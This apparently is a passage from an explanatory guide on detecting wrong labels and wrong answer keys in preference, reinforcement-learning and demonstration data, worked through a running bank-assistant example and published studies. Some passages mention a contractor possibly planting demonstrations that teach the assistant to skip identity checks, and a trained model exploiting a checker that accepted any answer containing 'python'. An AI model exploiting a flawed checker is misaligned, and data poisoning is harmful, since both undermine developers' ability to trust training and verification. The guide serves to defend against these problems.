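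More selective flipping has had mixed results. On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues flipped only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and win rates rose by less than a point. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar test on two sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on all the labels, then flipped those that still conflicted with its scores, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. On both datasets, DPO improved the model more with the flipped labels than with the originals. The paper notes that wrong labels and hard-to-judge pairs get similar reward scores, so some of the flipped labels may have been right.

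### Larger models can use more of the data

If hard pairs are valid but too difficult, a more capable model should be able to learn from more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this on the Argilla data with three sizes of Qwen-2.5. They ranked the pairs from easy to hard, measured performance as training moved through the ranking, and fitted a curve to the results. The best share to train on was the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

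This is better evidence than the flip test. Each model had its own ranking, but the rankings largely agreed on which pairs were easy. So roughly a sixth of the dataset hurt the smallest model and helped the largest, which would be hard to explain if those labels were mostly wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the last 19% of pairs are errors or need a model larger than 14 billion parameters.

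The right cutoff for the bank therefore depends on which model it is training. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the result was slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking. The bank should also keep the pairs it leaves out of training, because its next model may be able to learn from them.

### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

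*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) takes the opposite approach to hard pairs. It argues that deleting a reversed pair wastes information, since the pair would be useful with its label corrected. During training, the method gives every pair three weights, one each for the label being right ("clean"), reversed ("flipped") or uninformative because neither answer is clearly better ("tied").

Suppose the bank has a pair about the customer who expected a refund of $220 and got $214. The preferred answer correctly explains that the exchange rate changed. The rejected one is friendlier and blames a $6 fee that doesn't exist. Training on other pairs has raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 10 and that of the friendly answer by 30. The method then does the following:

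1. It computes the margin, 0.01 × (10 − 30) = −0.2.
2. It compares this with the recent average over all pairs. If the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the standardized margin is z = (−0.2 − 0.35)/0.5 = −1.1.
3. It scores the three possibilities. Clean gets z/0.55 = −2, flipped gets −z/0.55 = 2, and tied gets −|z|/1.15 = −0.96. Each score also includes a constant for how likely that possibility was to begin with, and this example assumes that all three are equal.
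4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The weights are 0.02 for clean, 0.93 for flipped and 0.05 for tied.
5. It computes its confidence from the largest weight, ((0.93 − 1/3)/(2/3))^0.8 = 0.92, and multiplies this by a maximum strength of 0.85 to get 0.78.
6. It uses the ordinary DPO loss for 22% of the total and the weighted mixture for 78%.

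Altogether, 73% of the weight goes to the reversed order, 23% to the recorded order and 4% to a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction. The recorded order was correct, so training now mostly teaches the assistant to blame a fee that doesn't exist, which will probably make the margin more negative the next time it is measured. If the pair had been deleted, the assistant would have learned nothing from it, but it wouldn't have been taught the wrong answer.

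A pair can lean toward "flipped" even when the model agrees with its label, because the method compares each pair's margin with the average. If the average margin were 0.65, a pair with a margin of +0.1 would also have a z of −1.1.

### How well the sorting works

Cho and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Their method won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next best method won 55.5%. It helped most with noisy data. On two fairly clean datasets, its win rates against DPO were 50.0% and 50.9%. After the researchers swapped the answers in 30% of the pairs, its win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%.

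Reversing labels accounts for much of the gain. In a test with a small model, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the "flipped" option, and only to 57.6% without the "tied" one. On these benchmarks, reversing pairs seems to have helped more than it hurt. None of the benchmarks was mainly about mathematics, where Selective DPO had done harm, and Cho and colleagues didn't compare their method with Selective DPO.

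They also checked whether the weights identified the swapped pairs. With 20% of the labels swapped, the "flipped" weight separated swapped pairs from the others with an AUC of 0.73. The results were much worse for swaps in what they call hard pairs. With 5% of the labels swapped this way, the "flipped" weight averaged 0.07 for swapped pairs and 0.28 for untouched pairs, and the AUC was 0.29, worse than guessing. With 30% swapped, the AUC was still only 0.59.

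One possible explanation is that the model already ranked many of the hard pairs incorrectly. Swapping the answers in such a pair makes the label agree with the model's mistake, so the pair looks clean. The correct original would have looked flipped, like the refund pair.

The method was only moderately good at recognizing ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs whose two answers had equal scores, the method's advantage over DPO rose from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But the average "tied" weight was 0.094 for these pairs and 0.084 for the rest, so the "tied" option can hardly explain the improvement by itself. On another dataset, in which several people had judged each pair, the average weight was 0.081 when they all agreed, 0.090 when they were split and 0.100 when most of them called it a tie. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small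 to classify a single pair.

On 8,000 pairs the model hadn't trained on, the "flipped" weight predicted whether an independent reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUC of 0.78. This is some evidence that the method finds real errors, but a reward model might also score the friendly answer about the fee higher. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not an audit of the dataset, but the bank could still use them to choose which pairs its staff should read first.

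### How noisy public preference data are

Reversing a suspicious pair makes sense only if its label is more likely wrong than right, so it would help to know how common errors are. Published estimates differ widely, even for the same dataset.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran cleanlab, the confident-learning package, on five public datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead checked whether a reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The model did so for only 70% to 80% of the pairs in four of the paper's five datasets. The fifth contained only programming tasks and had fewer disagreements, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easy to spot.

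| Dataset | Flagged by cleanlab | Pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | – |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | 20–30% (Djuhera and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | 20–30% (Djuhera and colleagues); 22.9% (Cho and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | 25% (*RLTHF*) |
| SHP | 48% | – |

None of these figures is a count of confirmed errors. Reward models make mistakes, and Djuhera and colleagues point out that some pairs contain nearly identical answers, so the recorded choice may be arbitrary. Such pairs are ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

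The cleanlab figures for HH-RLHF and SHP are especially doubtful as error rates. Pan and colleagues scored single answers, and their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600, twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set. The classifier therefore seems to have had to guess whether an answer was the preferred one without seeing the alternative. Even a perfect judge would often guess wrong, because a decent answer may have lost to a better one. Random guessing would disagree with half of the labels, and the figure for SHP is close to that.

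### Checking pairs against their neighbors

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) look for errors by comparing each example with similar ones, and they include a rule to protect rare prompts. For each example, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They put one of these in the model's prompt as a worked example and measure how much this changes the probability of the recorded answer. An example looks suspicious if it makes the recorded answers to similar prompts less likely.

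They tried this on 8,433 answers with the top helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2, a newer version of HelpSteer. The method flagged 344. They could form 70 pairs of a flagged answer and a similar one with a low rating, and another language model judged whether the two answers in each pair had the same fault. It confirmed 18 of the 70 (26%), compared with 4 of 70 pairs built from unflagged answers. The confirmed faults included invented citations and wrong dates.

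Repairing or removing the flagged pairs in HH-RLHF and retraining raised the model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer by 0.5% to 0.6%. At an early checkpoint, 57% of the pairs with confirmed errors opposed the model's actual update, but so did 37% of the clean pairs, which shows that a valid pair can easily conflict with what the model is learning from the others.

The rule for rare prompts uses this score:

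uniqueness = 1 − (number of examples that list this one among their 15 nearest)/15.

Song and colleagues don't delete an example if its uniqueness is above 0.9, which means that at most one other example lists it as a nearest neighbor. This rule would probably protect a lone question about an inherited deposit box, but probably not the bank's three credit-score questions. Each of those is likely to be among the nearest neighbors of the other two, which would make its uniqueness at most 1 − 2/15 = 0.87, so the filter could delete all three. Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 would protect groups of three. The rule only prevents deletion, so the method could still reverse the label on a rare pair.

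## Wrong answer keys and problems too hard to solve

Demonstrations and preference pairs include written answers, but a reinforcement learning dataset supplies only a problem and a recorded answer, called the key. Suppose the bank trains its assistant this way on refund problems such as the €200 purchase that cost $220, where the key is $214 because the exchange rate changed. If the model never answers $214, either the model or the key could be wrong.

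### What eight failed attempts show

The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, often eight. The checker, the program that compares answers with the key, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight attempts match the key, those two have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If none matches, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

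Many developers therefore use pass-rate filtering, which drops problems that the model never solves. This removes problems with wrong answer keys, but also valid problems that are too hard for the model at that point. It also removes problems where the checker rejected correct answers or the model reached its output limit before finishing.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem is beyond the model. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of no success in k independent attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ:

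| True pass rate | No success in 8 attempts | No success in 64 | No success in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 36% |

Suppose the bank has 50 problems with wrong keys that the model never matches, 100 valid problems with a pass rate of 5%, and 40 valid problems with a pass rate of almost zero. After 8 attempts each, about 156 problems have no successes, and 32% of those have wrong keys. After 64 attempts, about 94 still have no successes, and 53% of those have wrong keys. The extra attempts produce at least one success on 62 more valid problems, but the 40 hardest still have none, so success counts can't distinguish them from the 50 with wrong keys.

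### How often the key is at fault

In programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of hidden tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model has to fix a reported bug. They used two AI models to look for tests that require something neither the bug report nor the code mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. They counted a suspected fault only if the test rejected a reasonable alternative fix written by one of the AI models.

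Among 512 sampled tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test flagged as faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two researchers checked 45 of the flagged tests by hand. Both agreed with all 8 flags on never-solved tasks but with only 25 of the 37 on sometimes-solved tasks, so the 20% may be too high. Adding the missing requirement to the bug report raised the average number of successes in eight attempts by 2.1. On one task, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

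Mathematics problems that a model never solves may more often be valid. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes a small model that failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 problems, after researchers had dropped those whose reference solution didn't match the key. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports on 98 problems that the researchers considered valid but their model never solved. When they added a simpler subproblem to the prompt, the model solved 78 of them at least once. The share of wrong keys depends on how people built the dataset, so the bank should check a sample of its own unsolved problems.

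Dropping unsolved problems may not improve the model, even when most of them have bad keys, because the model wasn't learning from them anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that training on audited tasks raised scores on two sets of new tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Just replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones didn't improve the average score. A pass-rate filter keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these made up about a fifth of the groups it learned from.

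*DeepVision-103K* (2026) reports something similar for mathematics problems with images. Pass-rate filtering left 99,000 problems, and a check with a stronger model then removed 22,000 of them for garbled content or disputed answer keys. Training with this check gave an average mathematics score of 70.1, compared with 67.9 without it. Some of the removed keys may have been correct, since the stronger model also makes mistakes.

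### Wrong keys the model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of wrong key. Suppose the correct answer is $214. If a typing error makes the key $21,400, the model will practically never give that answer. This "inactive" key wastes attempts but doesn't teach the model anything false. If the key is $220 because a clerk forgot about the exchange rate, the model may well make the same mistake. Training on this "active" key rewards the mistake and penalizes the correct answer.

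An equation from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, helps explain why the rewards can't always reveal the cause. If c is the model's chance of answering a problem correctly, then in their simplified model of GRPO it changes at the rate

dc/dt = η (J/σ) c² (1 − c)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. For a valid problem that the model can't solve, J is 1 but c is 0, so nothing changes. For an unproducible wrong key, c may be high but J is 0, so again nothing changes. In both cases, every reward is 0. For a producible wrong key, J is negative and the model gets worse.

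A wrong key that the model can produce can also make a problem look easy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a model's own wrong answers as keys. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give those answers, but its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was 9 points lower. A filter that drops problems with low pass rates would have kept many of these.

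### Replacing the key with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong answer keys. Early on, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose at a similar rate on problems with correct and wrong keys, because training on correct keys improves skills that the problems with wrong keys also require. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Classifiers show a similar pattern when they learn common cases before they memorize wrong labels.

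In their theory, this works as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one group to the other. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The theory also assumes that the model is more likely at the start to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key.

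Their method, online label refinement, uses the early phase to correct keys during training:

1. For the first five passes through the data, it uses the recorded keys and notes the most common of the model's eight answers to each problem, along with its share.
2. After that, it fits a straight line to these shares and checks whether they have risen by more than 0.05 per pass.
3. It checks whether the current majority answer has also been the most frequent majority answer so far.
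4. If both checks succeed, it uses the majority answer as the key. Otherwise it uses the recorded one.

Suppose the refund problem has the wrong key, $220, and over six passes the model answers $214 in 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6 of its eight attempts per pass. The share of $214 answers rises by an average of 0.1 per pass and the majority answer never changes, so the method replaces $220 with $214.

These are the average scores on six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8 before training.

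| Share of wrong keys | Unproducible keys, ordinary training | Unproducible keys, with refinement | Producible keys, ordinary training | Producible keys, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The method helped in every case, but the gain depended heavily on the settings. With 50% producible wrong keys, a slope threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9, while 0.025 gave 35.4 and 0.075 gave 36.8. On an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the gains at 50% were only 1.2 points with producible keys and 0.3 with unproducible ones. Yang and colleagues also created the wrong keys artificially, by using strings the model was unlikely to write or by substituting the model's own wrong answers during training.

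They also tried keeping only low-loss examples, a common way to avoid wrong labels in classifiers. With producible wrong keys on 50% of the problems, the score fell to 18.1. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that all the attempts got the same reward, so the method had selected problems the model could learn little from.

### How the rule could overwrite a correct key

Now suppose the recorded key is the correct one, $214. In most of the bank's refund problems the exchange rate hasn't changed, so the model earns rewards for repeating the original amount. It does the same here, answering $220 in 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6 of its eight attempts. These are the same counts as before, so the refinement method replaces the correct key with $220. The model had been learning nothing from this problem, but now it earns a reward for the wrong answer.

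Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They say in a footnote that the correct answer to every problem should be within the model's reach, and they treat other problems as invalid and out of scope. But the hardest valid problems are the ones that fail this condition, and the bank can't remove them in advance without knowing which they are.

In the experiments, more than 90% of the majority answers that the method selected were correct. It selected over 40% of the problems with correct keys and over 40% of those with wrong keys, though replacing a key does no harm when the majority answer matches it. Results may be much worse on harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 and 73% of AIME 2024, a harder competition. The bank could recheck a key when it sees a rising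 majority answer, but shouldn't change the key automatically.

### When the checker is wrong

Even with a correct key, a checker can misjudge an answer. Checkers that follow fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). According to Gupta and Joshi, such checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

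Many of these failures are trivial. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) lists checkers that reject "5, 3, 4" when the key is "3, 4, 5" and order doesn't matter, or "C" when the key is "C)1000". Sometimes the checker is the wrong tool. A program that only normalizes answers can't extract one from a longer solution, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) doesn't count this as a bug. The bank would still have to add an extraction step, or its refund problems might look unsolvable.

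Language models used as checkers more often make false positives, accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one had a false-positive rate of 34% and a false-negative rate of 16%. In Rad and colleagues' model, where errors are random, these rates would only slow learning, because J is still 1 − 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.5. But real errors often follow a pattern that the model being trained can learn to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that a checker's initial error rate doesn't fully explain how training turns out. In one of its experiments, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker.

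False negatives distort pass rates by making a valid problem look too hard, and false positives do so by making an unsolved one look solved. In the SWE-Gym audit, at least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores, so the harm from false positives may depend on whether the model can exploit them.

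### Finding out why a problem is unsolved

The bank should start by reading a few failed attempts. If they stop in the middle of a calculation, the length limit is too low. Staff can test the checker by submitting the recorded answer in several forms, such as "$214", "214.00" and "214 dollars".

If neither is at fault, the bank can make more attempts, which will solve many moderately hard problems. For the hardest ones, it needs a stronger model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times and kept only those where at least one of two much stronger models reached the key's answer within two tries. They then gave 11 smaller base models 1,024 attempts each at every problem. On 41 of the problems, all 11 models failed every attempt, so a problem can go unsolved in more than 11,000 attempts even though a stronger model confirms its key. The discarded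 keys weren't necessarily wrong, because the stronger models may have failed on valid problems too.

An answer key is also suspect if a stronger model's attempts mostly agree on a different answer. If the answers are scattered, the problem may just be hard, or its wording may leave something out. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral used this idea in training its first reasoning model. Mistral filtered its problems with an existing model, trained a 24-billion-parameter model on what was left, and used that model to grade the whole original collection again. It then removed problems that were still unsolved and those where most of the 16 attempts agreed on an answer other than the key. Mistral's researchers argue that filtering only once, with the weaker model, would have discarded many difficult but valid problems.

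Models that agree can still share a mistake, so someone should solve problems with disputed keys again without looking at the recorded answers. For the refund, an employee can take both exchange rates from the card records and do the calculation. *Noisy Data is Destructive* corrected 372 of 600 keys in a dataset of database questions, with one person proposing each correction and another checking it. Models trained on the corrected keys scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

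Problems with confirmed keys that the model still can't solve should go into a separate file, and the bank should try them again later in training. Until a key is confirmed, a late success is more convincing the harder the key is to reach by mistake. A match with $214 is good evidence, because a model is unlikely to get that number without using the new exchange rate, but a match with $220 proves little, because the model also gets that number by ignoring the exchange rate.

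## Getting evidence from outside the training run

An employee can check a refund key by redoing the calculation from the card records, but most flagged examples have no answer that anyone can calculate. In the safe-deposit box demonstration, for example, a customer writes that her mother has died and asks how to open her mother's box. The recorded answer skips the bank's usual security questions and asks for the court document that names the executor. A clerk may have forgotten the questions, or someone may be trying to teach the assistant to skip identity checks. The answer may also be correct, if the bank's rules drop the security questions when the customer who could answer them has died.

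Getting evidence that could distinguish between these explanations can take anywhere from seconds, for a search, to weeks, for collecting new conversations, so it makes sense to start with the quickest kinds.

### Similar examples

The cheapest check is to find the examples most similar to the flagged one and see whether their labels agree with its label. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for identifying radio transmitters by their signals, uses this score:

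consistency = (number of the k nearest neighbors with the same label) / k.

As with held-out predictions, the embeddings should come from a model that hasn't trained on the labels being checked. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) describes an early method that uses only embeddings.

This check separates mislabeled examples from complex ones. The savings request tagged "close account" has neighbors tagged "transfer", so its consistency is close to 0. A question about a foreign refund has neighbors that are also refund questions and share its tag, so its consistency is close to 1, no matter how often the model gets it wrong.

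Rare examples get low consistency scores unless k is small. With k = 10, each of the bank's three credit-score messages can score at most 0.2, even if all three tags are right. With k = 2, each can score as high as 1. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that larger values of k sometimes lowered accuracy in tests with k from 5 to 200 on two text datasets. *SEI-SHIELD* keeps a minimum number of examples from every class, because a strict cutoff can nearly empty some classes. That minimum wouldn't protect a rare kind of message inside a large class.

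Nguyen et al. (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, run a second check when an example's label differs from its neighbors' labels. They predict the label with a model trained only on verified examples, and the original label remains suspect only if the prediction also differs from it. A singleton will often fail both checks, since no verified example resembles it.

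Neighbors can also share a labeling mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that reviewers of a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents moved 3,878 pages out of the "letter" category, and that 84% of those pages were memos. A misfiled memo may have many other misfiled memos around it. A neighbor that is a copy of the flagged example also adds little evidence, and about 35% of the dataset's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

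Demonstrations have no tags to compare, so someone has to compare what the answers do. For the deposit-box answer, they would check whether similar answers include the security questions.

### Review by language models

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024) estimate that labeling with language models costs 100 to 1,000 times less than using people. They combined judgments from four models, each given four prompts, on whether texts agreed with their sources. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident that a recorded label was wrong, it was right over two-thirds of the time.

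A harder test uses only examples that a model has already failed, which is closer to the bank's situation. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, checked 100 pairs of yes/no questions about photographs, all of which a model had got wrong according to the recorded labels. They found 37 pairs with wrong labels, 45 with correct labels and 18 that were ambiguous. Three language models from different companies then answered the questions without seeing the labels, and a pair passed only if the majority agreed with both of its labels. The vote rejected 36 of the 37 mislabeled pairs, but also 15 of the 45 correct ones.

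This review was very good at catching errors but would have thrown out a third of the valid hard examples. The numbers may be optimistic, because Qi and Wang used the same 100 pairs to calibrate the procedure. The review was still worthwhile, since on separate pairs that a person had labeled, the model scored 87.4% before further training, 80.8% after training on unchecked failures and 92.4% after training on checked ones.

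The share of label errors that language models find depends heavily on the data. Guo flagged a label only if two language models both rejected it. On ImageNet photographs chosen because classifiers failed on them, 86% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the models found 68% of the errors. Guo then tried ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled a classifier but had already been screened by people for a single clear object. A human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 photographs, and the two models together caught one of the 14.

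Models can be more lenient than people, too. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a majority of three people called 15.7% of 127 questions badly annotated or ambiguous, while two language models flagged 2.6% and 10.5%. A model's objection is therefore best used to decide which examples people check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this with two logic datasets in which about 42% of the examples had annotation errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), people inspected 344 disputed fact-checking examples. The model was wrong on 68, and the rest had wrong labels or were debatable.

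### Why several models may share a mistake

If three reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging an answer, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. But language models train on much the same text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models. By the standard formula, that makes them worth

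10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its judgment with weaker, redundant ones.

Choosing a reviewer model from another company should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors. It also reports more shared errors among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Even a different type of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes language models that repeated nearly all the confident errors of a grading model that was not a language model.

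This matters most for rare examples. Public text describes security questions thousands of times but may never describe the bank's own rule on deposit boxes, so every reviewer may object to the recorded answer for the same bad reason. The bank should give reviewers the relevant rules along with the customer's message. Hossain and colleagues also recommend testing reviewers on trusted examples to find the mistakes they share, and the bank should include some rare cases in its test. Without these steps, model review can still separate many errors from complex examples, but an objection to a rare example is weak evidence.

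A second model can be told to defend the labels that a first model flags. In *From Small to Large* (2026), one model flagged 136 answer keys for medical exam questions, and a reviewer model told to defend the keys still rejected 125 of them. No clinician had checked the flags, so it's unclear how many of the 125 were wrong.

### Records of origin

A record of who supplied an example, and when, helps separate poisoned examples from rare ones. It is most useful for checking whether other suspicious examples came from the same source. A clerk's mistake usually appears among hundreds of ordinary answers by the same clerk, while the contractor's forty demonstrations all came from one source.

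But an honest specialist can look like the contractor. Someone in the bank's legal department deals with court orders, powers of attorney and estates, so most of their answers will be unusual and many will be flagged.

The scanned documents show that origin can strongly predict content even when nobody has planted anything. They came from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and most pages carry an identification number stamped during the litigation. A classifier using only features of these stamps picked the right one of 16 categories 69% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* suggests that similar documents may have been filed together and then numbered together.

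So a high share of flagged examples isn't enough to show that a contributor's work is bad. It helps to compare each example with that person's usual work. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, treats votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them as the most likely to be inconsistent. Similarly, an answer about an estate is normal for the legal specialist but unusual for a clerk who usually replaces lost cards.

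Details that are hard to fake are better evidence than the flag rate. The specialist's answers should match real conversations in the bank's chat system, have dates spread over normal working days, share a subject, and follow a written rule. The contractor's might all have arrived in one afternoon, with no matching customers and the same odd phrase in each. But an attacker may use an employee's account, and a log that contributors can edit proves little. Often there is no log, as with the tobacco archive, where nobody documented who first assigned the categories.

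### Fresh labels from people, with reasons

A fresh annotator should get only the example and the instructions, because seeing a label may make people more willing to accept it. The people who checked confident learning's flags saw both the recorded and suggested labels, and the student reviewers in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* were asked whether each page fitted its recorded category. Nahum and colleagues instead had two experts label examples without seeing the existing labels, which the language models had disputed. The experts agreed with each other on 76% of these examples at first and on 93% after discussion.

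The remaining problem is to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed for this, in which annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence made the second true, false, or neither.

1. Four annotators labeled every pair. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.
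2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 combinations of a label and a reason, including their own, without names attached. That produced 7,732 judgments.
3. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it now rejected their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first sentence gives a price for newspaper inserts that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second puts the price at up to $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence false because the first gives a price in cents. On rereading, that annotator rejected this reason, since a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other annotators still accepted the reason.

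The 500 pairs had 878 different labels after the first round and 749 after the second, so about 15% of the labels were errors by this definition. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair. If the researchers had kept only the majority label, they would have deleted many answers that the annotators who gave them still supported after a second look.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways of finding the 129 withdrawn labels. This is how many were among the top 100 suspects on each list:

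| Ranking based on | Withdrawn labels in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | 15 |
| Average confidence during training | 24 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the reasons | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgments of the reasons | 47 |

A few trained people who saw written reasons did better than 100 crowd workers who didn't. GPT-4 was also given the reasons, but the training score didn't use them, so comparing the two favors GPT-4. The training score was still useful as a second signal, since the best overall ranking in the study came from ranking labels by how many annotators chose them and breaking ties by average confidence.

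The method is slow. The four annotators spent about 164 hours in total, or 20 minutes per pair. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had language models write and judge the reasons instead. The models could justify almost any label, and gave reasons for nearly all three on every pair, while people had used 1.8 labels on average. When the models then scored their own reasons, the 100 labels they ranked as most suspect included between 12 and 31 of those that people had withdrawn.

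The cleaned data gave a more mixed result. Zuo and colleagues trained BERT to predict the opinions of 100 crowd workers. Its F1 score was 0.58 with all the first-round labels, 0.55 without the labels people had withdrawn, and 0.59 to 0.64 without those the models rejected. But removing labels usually made the predicted split of opinion less accurate, whether people or models chose which labels to remove. One likely reason is that deleting minority labels makes people look more unanimous than they are.

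*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the VariErr data. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, but the odds that its annotator later rejected it were about a third lower. Part of the ninefold difference arises because the study identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. The second result is more informative because it shows that people tend to stand by their reading of an ambiguous text. A label that its annotator defends with a sensible reason is therefore more likely to be a legitimate alternative than a mistake.

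Their estimates also imply that a typical annotator withdrew about 7% of their own labels, while one who was a standard deviation more error-prone withdrew about 21%. The sentence pair being labeled had little effect on this rate. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they are another reason to record who labeled each example.

One fresh opinion isn't enough. Guo's annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels in a set of photographs whose correct labels were known. For the deposit-box answer, the bank could ask three employees to write their own replies from the customer's message and the rulebook, with a reason for each step. Their wording will differ, so the bank should compare only their decisions, such as which proof of identity they ask for. If they disagree and all defend their reasons, the case is ambiguous or the rule is unclear.

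### More examples of the same kind

The slowest check is to find or write requests similar to an example that has no close matches, and have them answered independently. This separates rare examples from mislabeled ones. Real requests are better than invented ones because staff will write only the variations they think of. The new examples must not come from the contributor under suspicion, whose other answers may carry the same planted pattern.

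Suppose the bank finds five more requests about dead customers' boxes and gives each to a different employee, who follows the rules correctly 90% of the time. If the recorded answer is right, the chance that all five match it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it is wrong, and each employee would make the same mistake only through an independent slip, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Five matches would then be about 59,000 times as likely if the recorded answer is right as if it is wrong.

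That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because employees who had the same training may share a misunderstanding. If there is a 5% chance of that, five matches have a probability of about 5% when the recorded answer is wrong and 56% when it is right, a ratio of only about 11 to 1. Asking people from different departments would reduce this risk more than asking five more people from the same team.

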